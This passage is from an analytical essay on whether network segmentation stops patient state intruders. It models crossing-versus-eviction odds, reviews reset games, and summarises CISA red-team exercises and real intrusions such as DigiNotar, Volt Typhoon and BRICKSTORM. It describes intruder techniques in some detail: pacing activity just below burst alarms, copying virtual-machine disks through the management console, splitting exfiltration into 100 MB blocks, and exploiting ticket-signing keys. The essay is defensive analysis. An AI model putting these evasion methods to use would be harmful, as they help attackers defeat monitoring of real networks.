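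A company may not notice that it has this problem. Its records of how long intruders stayed include only detected intruders, so the average can look excellent while the worst intruder is still inside. Patient intruders are the most likely to be missing from these records.

Variation in the length of stay matters even among intruders whom defenders find. If the company evicted every intruder after exactly 10 days, the chance of four crossings would be 0.04 percent, a tenth of the chance when stays vary but average 10 days. Most successful intrusions come from the occasional long stay, so shortening the longest stays helps more than shortening typical ones.

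### Moving slowly

Many alarms respond to bursts of activity, such as one account trying hundreds of machines in an hour. An intruder can avoid triggering them by moving slowly and using ordinary logins. Powell describes how intruders use the tools already on a machine and blend in with the network's normal patterns of activity, which gives them time to find what they want.

But slow movement also gives the defenders more time. Suppose searches, routine credential changes and luck would remove the intruder after 90 days on average, and alarms about bursts of activity bring that average down to 10. An intruder who spends 90 days on each boundary instead of 30 sets off none of those alarms. It then has an even chance of crossing each boundary and about a 6 percent chance of crossing all four, which is 16 times its chance at the faster pace.

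If the intruder slows down further, to 180 days per boundary, its chance of success falls to 1.2 percent. At 360 days it is below 0.2 percent, lower than when the intruder was moving fast. The intruder does best by moving just slowly enough to avoid the alarms.

This suggests that defenders should put effort into searches that don't depend on how active the intruder is. In the example, if searches and credential changes removed even a silent intruder after 30 days on average, an intruder that took 90 days to cross each boundary would be back to 0.4 percent. Stricter alarms for bursts of activity would only make it move a little more slowly.

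### Routes that open over time

Crossings can take time because the intruder is working on a flaw or because it is waiting for somebody to make a connection, and a constant λ doesn't distinguish between the two. *Farsighted Risk Mitigation of Lateral Movement Using Dynamic Cognitive Honeypots* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) models the second case and shows how an intruder can reach a machine that looks safely separated on any given day.

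In one example, there are two users and three servers, and neither user can ever connect to server three, which holds the valuable data. The intruder starts on the first user's computer and steals a login when that user connects to server one. Later, the second user downloads a file that the intruder has altered on server one. That user then connects to server two, which later connects to server three. The complete route to server three is never open all at once, but the intruder gets there by keeping control of each machine it has taken and waiting for the next connection.

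If the middle two connections had happened in the reverse order, the intruder would not have reached server three in the same time. An audit of one day's connections would therefore miss this route, as would a check of whether the two users can reach the data directly.

Huang and Zhu's defence is a honeypot, a decoy machine that legitimate users have no reason to touch. They move it among idle machines so the intruder can't learn where it is. They find that if there is no chance of catching the intruder at its starting machine, the target falls with probability 1 over unlimited time, apart from rare special cases. A decoy linked directly to the starting machine keeps the probability below 1 but can't bring it to zero. This agrees with the simple race, although they also assume that one detection lets the defender clean the whole network and that the intruder never breaks in again from outside.

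They also report a condition under which the target has "zero vulnerability" for an unlimited time, but the condition gets stricter the longer the intrusion lasts. By their formula, guaranteeing a risk of no more than about 10 percent over 1,000 changes in the network's connections means that the intruder's chance of leaving its first machine can be only 1 in 10,000 at each change. Over 10,000 changes, it can be only 1 in 100,000. A network with any fixed chance of a successful move, however small, eventually fails the condition.

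### Evicting intruders whom nobody has found

Defenders can also remove intruders without detecting them, by changing every credential and rebuilding machines from clean copies on a schedule. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender competing to control one resource, such as a password or a server.

Either player can take control at any time by paying a fixed cost. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the cost of its moves:

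benefit = share of time in control − (cost per move × moves per unit of time)

If the defender resets the resource often enough, the attacker's best choice is to give up. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, a 2012 application of the game by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, gives the thresholds. Suppose a takeover costs the attacker as much as 60 days of control is worth. If the defender resets at regular intervals of less than 60 days, even an attacker who learns the time of the last reset loses money on each takeover. An attacker who learns nothing about the timing drops out at any interval below 120 days, because a takeover at a random moment lasts only half the interval on average.

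Frequent resets are worthwhile only if each one takes few resources. When a move takes both sides the same resources, a defender who resets at random intervals against an attacker who learns from each move gets a benefit of about 0.13, where 1 would be permanent control with no resources spent. When the attacker needs four times as many resources per move as the defender, the benefit rises to 0.75. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend virtual machines, which staff can restore from a clean copy in a couple of minutes. They also suggest splitting a secret over several servers so that the attacker has to take over all of them.

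Predictable resets are risky when they are too infrequent to drive the attacker out. An attacker who works out that a company changes its passwords every 90 days can strike just after each change and keep control almost all the time. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend random intervals.

Random intervals have a drawback in the crossing model, because some gaps are long and give the intruder more time. Suppose the company resets everything every 30 days on average, and the intruder gets a new foothold at once and goes undetected. The intruder's chance of crossing all four boundaries before the next reset is 1.9 percent with fixed intervals and 6 percent with fully random ones. Van Dijk and colleagues found in experiments that a fixed wait followed by a random one improved the defender's score over purely random play. A maximum wait would also make sense for a segmented network.

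Resets can make up for poor detection. If the company with 90-day eviction also resets everything at random, every 30 days on average, the intruder's chance of crossing four boundaries in one attempt falls from 32 to 3.4 percent. If the intruder always returns at once, the average time it needs to succeed rises from 194 days to about 21 months. These figures assume that each reset removes every foothold, including any in the system that carries out the resets.

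FlipIt suits some assets better than others. A defender can make a stolen password useful again by resetting it, but can't take back a copied archive. An attacker who needs to see the archive only once may also think an hour-long takeover is worth the effort, so the result that attackers drop out is much less reassuring for archives. That result applies better to standing access, where the attacker wants to keep reading new work.

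The game also has no segments. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends it to attackers helped by insiders, restates the rule that a player can't control part of the resource, so the game can't represent a partial stop. *FlipThem*, an earlier extension, has several resources and two kinds of attacker, one that must control all the resources at once and one that needs only a single resource. A company that stores the same secret in three compartments makes the attack easier for the second kind, even if each compartment is well protected.

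### Which numbers somebody would have to measure

To use the crossing model on a real network, a company needs λ for the easiest route to the asset, and testers can estimate it by timing their own crossings. It also needs the full range of times to eviction, including exercises in which nobody noticed the testers. If the testers list every foothold they plant, staff can check whether an eviction was complete. The company can also measure how long testers take to get back in after an eviction, but only if the exercise continues past the first detection.

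These numbers have to come from outside the model, and some of them depend on the attacker rather than the network. The company doesn't know how often a particular state will try again, how much it would spend, or whether its methods resemble the testers'. FlipIt has the same problem. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) points out that the game relies on detailed prior knowledge about the attacker, which defenders may be unable to verify in advance.

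A company also can't simply measure an intruder's overall chance of success by testing complete attacks. If a hundred test attacks all failed, the true chance of success per attack could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out anything above 0.4 percent would take about 750 failures in a row, and each attack might last months. In practice the company has to estimate the chance of crossing each boundary separately and multiply the results, which gives the wrong answer if the boundaries share a weakness that the testers missed.

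## What happened when government red teams attacked segmented networks for months?

CISA has run a handful of long test attacks on real networks. Its red teams are authorised testers who attack an organisation as a real adversary would. A few people inside the organisation, known as trusted agents, know about the exercise, but its ordinary defenders usually don't. Four CISA advisories published between 2023 and 2026 describe attacks on five unnamed organisations.

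These exercises were harder for the attackers than the Bishop Fox test. The credentials belonged to real staff and didn't work everywhere, and defenders might catch the team.

### Through the management servers

CISA (2023) describes a three-month exercise in 2022 at a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. The operator had asked for the test, and CISA considered its security mature. Firewalls separated the sites from one another and divided the network within each site.

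The team got in by phishing. It learned that some ordinary users had administrator rights on an important server, and phished one of them. The server had a setting that let the team impersonate the central login system and take control of the domain before it had started moving between sites.

The team could now forge a login for almost any account, but it still needed a permitted connection to each site. The servers that install software on the operator's machines provided those connections, because the firewalls let them reach their counterparts at every other site. At one site, only the domain controllers, which run the login system, could communicate between the public and private parts of the network. The team already controlled the login system, so it crossed through the domain controllers. The hypothetical company with 100 sealed segments and one management server had much the same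 weakness.

The trusted agents had chosen two specialised servers as targets. Both were in separate networks, and the people who ran them used workstations with their own firewalls. The team used the system that manages staff devices to take over three workstations connected to the targets, but it never got into either server.

At one of them, a prompt for a one-time code blocked the login, although the team had found likely passwords. The team had a plan for reaching the other server that CISA calls "seemingly viable", but the attack phase ended before the team could try it. The team had found an employee's open session to the gateway in front of that server. It had also found that the network trusted about 65,000 public cloud addresses, and that the team could get one of them from the cloud provider.

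CISA also believes the team could have used open sessions on the captured workstations to get into any machine those employees could reach. If so, the one-time code protected the login but not the sessions that people had already opened. The intruder in the hypothetical company used such a session to get from the office into research.

The defenders showed no sign of noticing the attack phase. The team then deliberately staged 13 events that should have provoked a reaction, such as creating administrator accounts and sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside machine. Ten of them, including the data transfer, drew no reported reaction. In the other three, defenders isolated a machine that was cataloguing the login directory, antivirus software removed a planted file, and four employees reported fake ransomware.

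Two of CISA's smaller findings show how resetting credentials on a schedule could fail to evict an undetected intruder. The operator required regular password changes, but the team recorded one user changing only the final character. One site had gone more than ten years without changing the key its login system uses to sign tickets. An intruder who steals that key can keep forging logins until someone replaces it, even if the company resets every ordinary password.

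### A segment the team could not leave

SILENTSHIELD, CISA's unannounced exercise at a federal organisation in 2023, comes closest to imitating a patient intruder. The team spent about five months acting as a state attacker and about three more working openly with the defenders.

The team entered through an unpatched web server in a part of the network that ran Solaris, an operating system for servers. CISA calls this part an enclave, but it was much less isolated than the enclaves described earlier, since some of its servers could connect directly to the internet. The machines had no central login system, but administrators had created nearly the same accounts on all of them, so the team didn't have to steal a separate login for each one. One disused account with a weak password gave the team access to much of the enclave.

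The team took longer to get into machines where somebody had changed that account's password. It got into them with an account belonging to a security scanner, which regularly logged in to every machine to look for vulnerabilities.

The team now controlled the whole Solaris segment. It stayed for months and had access to sensitive databases, but it couldn't get into the Windows part of the network because it had no Windows credentials.

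This is the clearest case of containment in the four advisories, though the network rules contributed little to it. CISA lists poor segmentation among its findings and blames it for letting the team move "into, within, and out of" both parts of the network. Several firewalls on the Solaris side were misconfigured or switched off by mistake. The team could probably have connected to the Windows side all along but lacked a login that worked there.

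So the team got into Windows separately, by phishing one employee. On an open file share, it found passwords left by a former employee, some of which hadn't been changed in over eight years. The organisation made its administrators work through dedicated servers, with different servers for different roles, but domain administrators occasionally used the same ones as the administrators of ordinary servers. The team took over one of these shared servers and stole a domain administrator's session when they logged in. Powell found the same weakness on another network.

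The team took over the domain and found no noticeable extra restrictions on the most sensitive Windows servers. It then showed that it could cross between Windows and Solaris unnoticed. That boundary had held for months, until the team got a Windows password from somewhere else.

The team also reached other federal bodies, through trust relationships between the organisation's login system and theirs. At one partner, it obtained an account with too few rights to take over any machines. It used that account to find a powerful account with a weak password at a second partner, and took over a machine there. CISA notes that audits rarely identify or test such routes, partly because of network ownership and legal agreements.

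After five months, the red team told the organisation's security operations centre, the staff who watch for intrusions, what it had been doing. The centre didn't appear to have been investigating, but some Solaris administrators had spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on their machines without telling the centre. The red team watched them and reinstalled its tools somewhere else.

Security software quarantined several of the team's tools, including the first phishing file, but staff didn't always read the alerts. A fault made another tool send out 8 GB of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the organisation's monitoring didn't classify it as unusual. The organisation also kept logs for only 60 to 90 days. If an intruder stayed for five months, the logs showing how it got in could be gone, and defenders need them to close that route.

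### Defenders who fought back

CISA's 2024 advisory *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an exercise of about three months at another infrastructure operator. Phishing failed here because a security product the red team didn't know about stopped the team's files from running. The team instead got in through a remote-control page that an earlier outside tester had apparently left on a web server.

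The server was in an outer zone, the part of a network that holds machines the internet can reach. A strict boundary should separate this zone from the internal machines, but here the separation was poor and both used the same file storage. The storage held the home folders of hundreds of users, and the team could read all of them because of an unsafe setting that the operator kept to support a few old systems. The team found 61 private login keys and a working password in plain text. Within a week it was on several servers, and about two weeks after entry it controlled the domain.

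The team then used a management server to access six sensitive systems in six separate address ranges. A single key stored on a shared server let the team past any boundaries between those ranges.

This time the defenders pushed back, helped by a warning from the red team, which considered its way in so dangerous that it reported the hole immediately. The operator started searching. Defenders took the website off the public internet but left the server running, and a week later they declared an incident. Over several weeks they removed the team from one machine after another until it held only four. CISA credits them with delaying the team's access to many sensitive systems and forcing it to spend its time rebuilding what it had lost. For a while, the defenders were doing well in the race to evict the team before it could cross the network.

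The defenders never finished removing the red team, though. The team had used a different method to keep its access to each of four Linux servers, so that finding one wouldn't expose the others. It also went unnoticed for months in an old part of the network that had no security software, and the defenders missed its activity in the Windows part.

The defenders did spot the intrusion on the management server, because somebody was using its key at unusual times and for unusually long periods. But a real response would have meant shutting down that server and hundreds of systems with it. Eventually the red team and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders would stop blocking and only report what they saw, so nobody knows whether the defenders could have removed the red team completely.

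The trusted agents then gave the team four more address ranges to attack. The team got into the first three but never found a path to the last, an internal network of industrial control devices, which run physical equipment.

The team also tried waiting for somebody to carry its tools into an isolated network. The operator's administrators had special workstations for use on sensitive networks that the team couldn't reach. The team took over some of these workstations and left its tools on them for several weeks, but it never received a connection from an isolated network and eventually lost access to the workstations. Either nobody moved them or the isolated networks blocked the tools' outbound connections. This is the only attempt in the advisories to cross a boundary only by waiting. It failed, though a state could wait much longer than a few weeks.

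The control network still had indirect links to the office. Control devices sent readings to a database on the office side, which the team could alter, and the operator relied on those readings for some of its decisions. The team also found a login on an employee's workstation for a screen showing the equipment's status, and used it to open the screen. It found no way to take over the devices themselves, but a path may have existed, because the team had too little time left to pursue this access further.

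In a later phase, the team tried to send out 1 GB of mock sensitive data, but a proxy probably blocked the transfer. The team then succeeded by sending the data in 100 MB blocks. Defenders cut off the machine some hours later. An egress limit has to count the total data sent, not just cap the size of each transfer.

### The same methods against two sets of defenders

In August 2026 CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs*, which covers simultaneous red team exercises at a government services organisation and a water utility. According to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), the red team used nearly identical methods against both. It took over the domains and reached sensitive business systems at both organisations, but the two groups of defenders behaved very differently.

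At the government organisation, default passwords on a web application let the team send phishing emails from an internal address (IntelFusions, *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did*, 2026). The team got onto four workstations, and a badly configured certificate service then gave it logins for privileged accounts. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) reports that the team read the security staff's email and saw that nobody responded to alerts about its activity. Thousands of false alarms, some rated more serious, had buried the real ones.

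At the water utility, three employees clicked on phishing links. The security staff isolated their workstations within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, although the alerts had only medium severity. But the red team had already copied a description of the whole domain, including its users, groups and computers, according to Trout's *A Water Utility Caught CISA's Red Team in Two Minutes*. A real intruder could have used that description in its next attempt.

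Ending the exercise there would have taught CISA little about the rest of the network, so the team moved to an assume-breach test, in which utility staff gave it an internal machine with an ordinary user's access. From that machine, the team found a plain-text password on a management server. The password belonged to an account with far too many rights over the login system, and the team used it to take over the domain.

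Trout, which sells access-control equipment, may be right that monitoring wouldn't have caught the weaknesses behind this takeover. But the team then copied credentials in bulk from the login system, an activity that CISA had listed in 2023 as giving defenders a chance to notice an intruder. Security staff who isolated a phished workstation in two minutes seem to have missed this much more serious step, so a company can't assume it detects intruders equally well at every boundary.

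The team then looked for the utility's control network. A saved connection file on an office workstation pointed to a gateway that was the only way into that network. The gateway accepted a password meant for a file-transfer service and didn't require a second factor. Once logged in, the team "had visibility over the OT network", as Trout quotes CISA (OT, or operational technology, is the industry's term for control systems).

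This boundary held only partly. The team got onto the gateway and could see what lay behind it, but the software it installed there couldn't connect back to the team because the gateway blocked outbound internet connections. Running the software also raised an alert, and staff quarantined the gateway. An intruder who installed nothing and relied on the login alone might not have set off that alert.

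In the utility's cloud services, the team couldn't get into user accounts that required a second factor. Trout calls this the only control that prevented anything rather than catching the team afterwards, but the outbound block also worked whether or not anybody was watching. Service accounts, which programs use instead of people, didn't require a second factor. By the end of the exercise, the team could read every user's email from the public internet. This was a partial stop, because the utility protected its control equipment but not its email.

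### What the boundaries that held had in common

| Organisation | Length of attack | Boundaries crossed | Boundaries that held | What defenders did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, 2022 | 3 months, including staged events | Between six sites, and between the public and private parts of one | Two sensitive servers (one-time code; time ran out) | Noticed nothing until the staged events |
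| Federal organisation, 2023 | About 5 months | Windows to Solaris after separate entries to both; into partner organisations | Solaris to Windows, until the team had Windows credentials | Administrators investigated informally; the security centre did not |
| Infrastructure operator, published 2024 | About 3 months, including staged events | Outer zone to internal network; six sensitive address ranges | Control network | Cut the team to four machines, then stood down by agreement |
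| Government services organisation, 2026 | Not given by Starks or Trout | Into sensitive systems and cloud services | None reported | Did not respond to alerts |
| Water utility, 2026 | Not given by Starks or Trout | Into sensitive systems and cloud services; onto the control gateway | Control network beyond the gateway; cloud accounts with a second factor | Isolated three workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes; later quarantined the gateway |

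The team took over the domain in all five organisations. It got in from outside through known flaws and default passwords, then crossed most internal boundaries with stolen logins, excessive rights or shared management servers. In none of these accounts did the team use a previously unknown software flaw to cross an internal boundary.

That is partly encouraging, because an organisation can fix these weaknesses with existing methods. But the exercises don't show what happens after it fixes them, when a state attacker would presumably start using flaws that defenders don't know about.

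When a boundary held on its own merits, the team couldn't use its existing access to get past it. In 2022 the team could forge a login for almost anyone, but a forged login didn't include the required one-time code. Control of every Solaris machine didn't give it a Windows password. In the exercise published in 2024, it controlled the domain but still had no route to the control network. The water utility's gateway failed at the login because it accepted a reused password, but its outbound block applied no matter who was logged in.

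In these networks, control of the domain usually worked like the shared credential in the earlier calculation. Once the team had it, only the boundaries that required something else were still obstacles.

Strong passwords had a more limited effect. The team tried to crack the passwords of 610 service accounts in 2022 and 115 in the exercise published in 2024, and failed every time. CISA says this slowed the team down early in the 2022 exercise. In both exercises the team took over the domain by another route, which fits the delay view, since strong passwords protected only one route.

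### Would more time have changed the results?

With more time, the team would probably have reached the server that survived because the attack phase ended, since they had a plan and most of what they needed. It is less certain that they would have reached the server behind the one-time code, because they had possible workarounds in mind but never tried them.

CISA thinks a real adversary could probably have moved from the Solaris systems to the Windows ones eventually, by guessing passwords over a long period or using passwords stolen elsewhere. The team later found several Windows service accounts with weak passwords, which supports that judgement. Prolonged guessing tends to be easy to detect, but this organisation wasn't monitoring its network very closely.

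In the exercise published in 2024, the red team took control of the domain in about two weeks, then gained several more address ranges over the remaining weeks without ever reaching the control devices. The containment view predicts this pattern, with large early gains that level off while the intruder is still inside. But this is one network, and the team was still opening new routes when it stopped. Nobody can say whether it would have found a way into the control network with more time.

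Extra time alone wouldn't have helped the red team much at the water utility, because defenders had isolated the phished workstations and the gateway. The team would have needed new footholds. In the organisations that weren't responding, every additional week helped the intruder.

A few months of testing can't establish that a boundary would last for years. Suppose an intruder needs one month on average to cross it, with a constant chance of success each day. The boundary would still survive a three-month attack about 5 percent of the time. Surviving three months therefore rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only average crossing times shorter than a month. Ruling out averages below two years would take about six years of continuous attack. The actual exercises provide even weaker evidence, because the teams spent much of each one reaching the final boundary and had only the remaining time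 to attack it.

A red team with a three-month deadline has to move faster than an intruder with three years, which probably makes the team easier to notice. It also gives up sooner on slow methods, such as waiting for an administrator to carry a laptop into an isolated network. The exercises may therefore overstate how often defenders would detect a patient intruder and understate how many network boundaries the intruder would cross.

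### How far the results apply elsewhere

Five organisations are a small sample, and not a random one. Four had asked for the test, perhaps because they took security more seriously than most, or because they knew they had a problem. Starks describes CISA's public red-team reports as rare, and the agency may well publish the exercises that others can learn the most from.

Even if the five organisations were a random sample, the fact that all five had their domains compromised would show only that more than about 55 percent of similar organisations would lose theirs, at 95 percent confidence. The water utility also lost its domain only after its staff had let the team back in. However, CISA gives some wider evidence in its 2024 advisory, noting that it is not unusual in most of its engagements to gain access to the central login system, and that few defenders can secure and monitor that system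 well.

The negotiated rules both helped and limited the teams. Trusted agents told them which systems or address ranges to attack, replaced a lost foothold at the water utility and called off the defenders in the exercise published in 2024. Real intruders get no such help. But they also don't report the weakness they used to get in, as the teams did in 2023 and in the exercise published in 2024, or leave the system logs intact for investigators, as the SILENTSHIELD team did. They can bribe an employee or come back the following year. None of these exercises approached the scale of the operations that RAND's top security level is meant to withstand.

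The biggest obstacle to applying these results to an AI laboratory's model weights may be the type of network tested. These were mostly ordinary office networks with sensitive systems attached, while a well-built enclave would have far fewer connections and its own login system. The closest example was the pair of specialised servers in 2022. CISA praised the segmentation around them, and the red team compromised neither, although it probably came close with one. The sensitive Windows servers in SILENTSHIELD had no special protection, and the team could get into them as soon as it controlled the domain. That contrast favours strict isolation, but it is based on two networks and a few months of attack.

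## What happened in real intrusions that lasted months or years?

Unlike the testers in CISA's exercises, real intruders have no agreed end date and don't write up what they did. Investigators have to reconstruct the route from surviving traces, which may cover only the last part of the intrusion. Real cases are therefore better evidence than the exercises of what a state does with a year inside a network, but they reveal less about where it tried to go and failed.

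### How long intruders stay

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers targeted attacks that the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, found an average of 393 days in a campaign that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder return). Google attributes the campaign to suspected Chinese groups.

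The 14-day figure is a poor guide to how long patient intruders stay. Mandiant counted only 16 percent of the groups it observed as espionage groups, and criminals often reveal themselves. In 44 percent of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers' demand for money, which spies have no reason to make.

A median is also unaffected by how long the longest cases last. If every espionage intrusion longer than 14 days had lasted ten times as long, the overall median would still be 14 days. All three figures, like a company's own records, leave out intruders nobody has found.

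The race between crossing and eviction shows roughly how much the choice of figure matters. Suppose again that an intruder takes 30 days on average to cross each of four boundaries, that discovery comes at a constant rate, and that eviction follows immediately. A median time to discovery of 14 days then corresponds to an average of about 20 days, and a median of 122 days to an average of about 176.

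| Dwell-time figure used | Chance of crossing all four boundaries before discovery |
|---|---|
| All intrusions, median 14 days | 3% |
| Espionage, median 122 days | 53% |
| BRICKSTORM, average 393 days | 75% |

A company that planned around the first figure would expect its network boundaries to stop nearly every intruder, but they would fail more often than not against the intruders it should worry about most. The calculation still overstates the company's chances, because it leaves out the time needed to evict intruders after finding them.

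In 48 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the organisation first heard of the intrusion from an outside party or from the attackers.

### Two weeks to the certificate servers

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the digital documents a browser uses to check that a website is genuine. In the summer of 2011, an intruder made it issue a false certificate for Google, which could be used to pose as Google. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on its investigation, traces the intruder's route almost day by day. The intrusion lasted only about five weeks, so it provides little evidence about patient intruders, but few victims have published such a detailed account of how an intruder crossed between network segments.

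On paper the network was well divided, with 24 segments, but its firewall had 156 rules, many of them exceptions. The eight servers that issued certificates were in a physically secured room, in a segment with no direct connection to the internet. A program in that segment collected customers' requests from a server in an inner zone, so the server's zone never needed to open a connection to the certificate segment.

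The intruder took over two web servers in the outer zone on 17 June, at least one of them through a known software flaw. There was suspicious activity on a database server in the office segment later that day, so the first boundary had delayed the intruder by only a few hours.

The next one lasted about two weeks. On 29 June the intruder was still scanning for ways into other segments, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues conclude that it was still confined to the office segment. It reached the certificate segment on 1 July. To control machines there from the internet, the intruder disguised remote-desktop traffic as ordinary encrypted web traffic and relayed it through machines already under its control.

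The intruder compromised all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers. According to SANS's *DigiNotar SSL Incident Response Report*, which summarizes Fox-IT's interim findings, the servers belonged to one Windows domain, and a single username and password gave access to all of them. The password was weak enough to guess by brute force. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments but used one login for its most valuable servers, much as Bishop Fox did on purpose in its test.

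The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July, 23 days after getting in. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, during a routine check. In Schwartau's terms, protection lasted 23 days and detection alone took 32. Detecting the scanning on 29 June would have left DigiNotar 11 days to respond before the first false certificate.

DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it found, shut down the servers at night and hired an outside firm. By the end of July, it thought it had contained the intrusion. The investigators found no trace of the intruder after 24 July, so the eviction may well have worked. But DigiNotar had missed a false certificate for Google, and in August somebody used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The company learned of this after a user in Iran posted a browser warning on a Google support forum on 28 August, and it was bankrupt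 by 20 September.

One control did hold. A server couldn't issue certificates without a private key stored in separate hardware, which staff activated with a smartcard. The smartcard for one certificate authority, which served retail payments, had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. Investigators could clear only that authority, even though the intruder controlled its server too.

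The other authorities had the same protection in principle, but DigiNotar had no records of when staff had used the cards, and some servers had been signing routine lists automatically, which required an active key. Requiring staff to activate a key in person gives little protection if they then leave it active.

### Five years inside critical infrastructure

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, breaks into American energy, water, transport and communications networks. In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), US agencies report signs that the group kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years. They believe its main aim is to prepare to disrupt equipment in a future crisis, rather than to steal information.

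At one water utility, the group logged in through the remote-access service with an administrator's credentials. Over nine months it moved to a file server, a domain controller, a database management server and finally a server next to the control systems. That server held saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The group listed these connections, and CISA thinks it may have been able to use them but does not report that it did. In another confirmed case, the group moved into a control system and could have entered a second.

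The group showed its patience most clearly by repeatedly copying victims' login databases so that it always had current credentials. In one case, it probably copied them from three domain controllers over four years. Regular password changes are little use against an intruder who can come back for the new ones. CISA advises victims to assume that the intruder controls the domain and to reset every account. They also have to change the login-ticket signing key twice, because the system keeps the previous key as well as the current one.

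CISA thinks that in some networks the group may also have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login would have stood out. The group took one administrator's browsing history and came back about four months later for the browser's stored passwords and the key to decrypt them.

Five years of access is limited evidence that segmentation only delays intruders, because CISA reports only one confirmed move into a control system. At the other victims, the boundary around the control systems may have held, or the group may have decided not to cross it yet. An intruder waiting for a war has good reason to stay out of the control systems until then, since activity on control equipment could give it away. For the same reason, the nine months at the water utility don't show how long the group needed to make the crossings, which it may have been able to do in a week.

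Some of the victims were also small organisations with limited security. The agencies' account is good evidence that state intruders will stay in networks for years and return to the same targets, but it isn't much of a test of well-built boundaries.

### Going underneath the boundaries

Most large organisations run many of their servers as virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Dozens may share one physical machine, and administrators manage them all from a central console. A firewall can separate two virtual machines as strictly as two physical ones, but whoever controls the console can copy the disk of either, whatever the firewall rules are.

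The intruders installed the BRICKSTORM backdoor on network appliances, such as remote-access devices, which usually can't run security software. They probably captured administrators' passwords on these appliances at login. They then used valid credentials to open the console that manages VMware virtual machines.

In at least two cases, according to Yoder and colleagues, the intruders used the console to copy key servers, such as domain controllers, login services and password vaults. They never switched the copies on and could read the files straight from the copied disks, so the copies' security software never ran. In one log, copying a domain controller took less than five minutes, and the intruder deleted the copy within half an hour.

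The intruder didn't need a permitted connection to the domain controller for this, so a list of the connections allowed into that server's segment wouldn't show the route. Dube's segmentedness score would reflect it only through the links to the console itself. Mandiant recommends strictly isolating these consoles and disconnecting them from the company's login directory. For an enclave, dedicated physical machines would be safer.

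Once the intruders had the credentials, they mostly used them to log in. They downloaded whole collections of source code from internal websites and read the email of developers, administrators and people whose work interested the Chinese state. At one company, they repeatedly accessed the server that stored its passwords, and traces there matched a tool that extracts all of them.

The intruders also prepared for being evicted. At one organisation, after the investigation had started, they installed a new copy of the backdoor on an internal console, with a timer that kept it silent until a date months later. A few weeks without suspicious traffic would not have shown that they were gone.

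### Boundaries that reportedly held

In 2024, MITRE, the non-profit behind the catalogue of attack techniques, had intruders in NERVE, an unclassified network it uses for research and prototypes. Security Affairs' *MITRE attributes the recent attack to China-linked UNC5221* dates the first access to 31 December 2023. The intruders used two previously unknown flaws in remote-access devices to get around the second login factor. MITRE's *Infiltrating Defenses* (2024) describes how they then used a stolen administrator account to move into the virtual-machine system.

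The intruders in MITRE's NERVE network had taken data by mid-January. From mid-February to mid-March, they tried to reach other systems, according to Anvilogic's *MITRE NERVE Cyberattack Report*. MITRE said that these attempts failed and that the intrusion didn't affect its main corporate network or its partners' systems. Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED* reports that the intruders had access for three months in total.

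This is the best case of a boundary holding, because the intruders are known to have tried to get further. They were also capable. Security Affairs reports that the traces overlapped with those of UNC5221, one of the groups to which Google attributes BRICKSTORM. Investigators could date the first access to the day, so at least some of the evidence went back to the beginning. Still, the failed attempts lasted only a month, and they could have failed for any reason from a blocked connection to a wrong password.

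In 2023 Chinese state hackers exploited a firewall flaw to enter a Dutch Ministry of Defence network used for unclassified research, and copied a list of user accounts from its login system. The network had fewer than 50 users and connected the ministry with two outside research institutes, according to SoS-VO's *Chinese Hackers Infect Dutch Military Network With Malware*. Dutch military intelligence said the intrusion did not damage the wider defence network because the research network was self-contained (The Record's *Dutch intelligence finds Chinese hackers spying on secret Defence Ministry network*).

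That explanation is plausible, but neither account gives the length of the intrusion, so readers can't tell from them whether the boundary held for a weekend or half a year. The stolen list could also help in a later attempt if the same people have accounts elsewhere in the ministry.

F5 sells equipment that manages and protects traffic to websites. On 9 August 2025 it discovered that a nation-state intruder had what it called long-term, persistent access to some of its systems (SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025)). BeyondMachines' *F5 Networks reports major Nation-State Breach* reports that the access lasted more than 12 months, but it is a secondary source and F5's wording was vaguer.

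The intruder reached the environment where F5 develops BIG-IP, its main product. It took part of the source code, information about flaws that F5 hadn't yet disclosed, and the set-up details of some customers. According to mnemonic's *Advisory*, there was no evidence that it had reached two of F5's cloud services or the source code of NGINX, another F5 product. Lowenstein Sandler's *F5 Security Incident* adds that investigators found no sign of access to financial systems or the customer database, or of tampering with the software F5 ships.

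If that is right, the intruder was kept out of part of F5's business, but security measures may not be the reason. NGINX began as a separate company, and its code may simply have been kept somewhere else. The separation also did little to protect the part of the business that the intruder was in. The intruder took a list of undisclosed flaws, which is about the most useful thing a spy could take from a company whose equipment protects other people's networks.

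A network boundary can appear to have held when nobody tried to cross it, as may have happened in a 2025 case from the Netherlands. Dutch intelligence found that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had reached the routers of small internet providers but not their internal networks (Defense-Aerospace's *MIVD and AIVD confirm router access by China-linked Salt Typhoon* (2025)). The providers' internal boundaries may have stopped the group, or it may already have had the data it wanted, because customers' traffic passes through the routers. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes spies who collect data and passwords from such devices and never need to go any deeper.

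### What "no evidence of access" is worth

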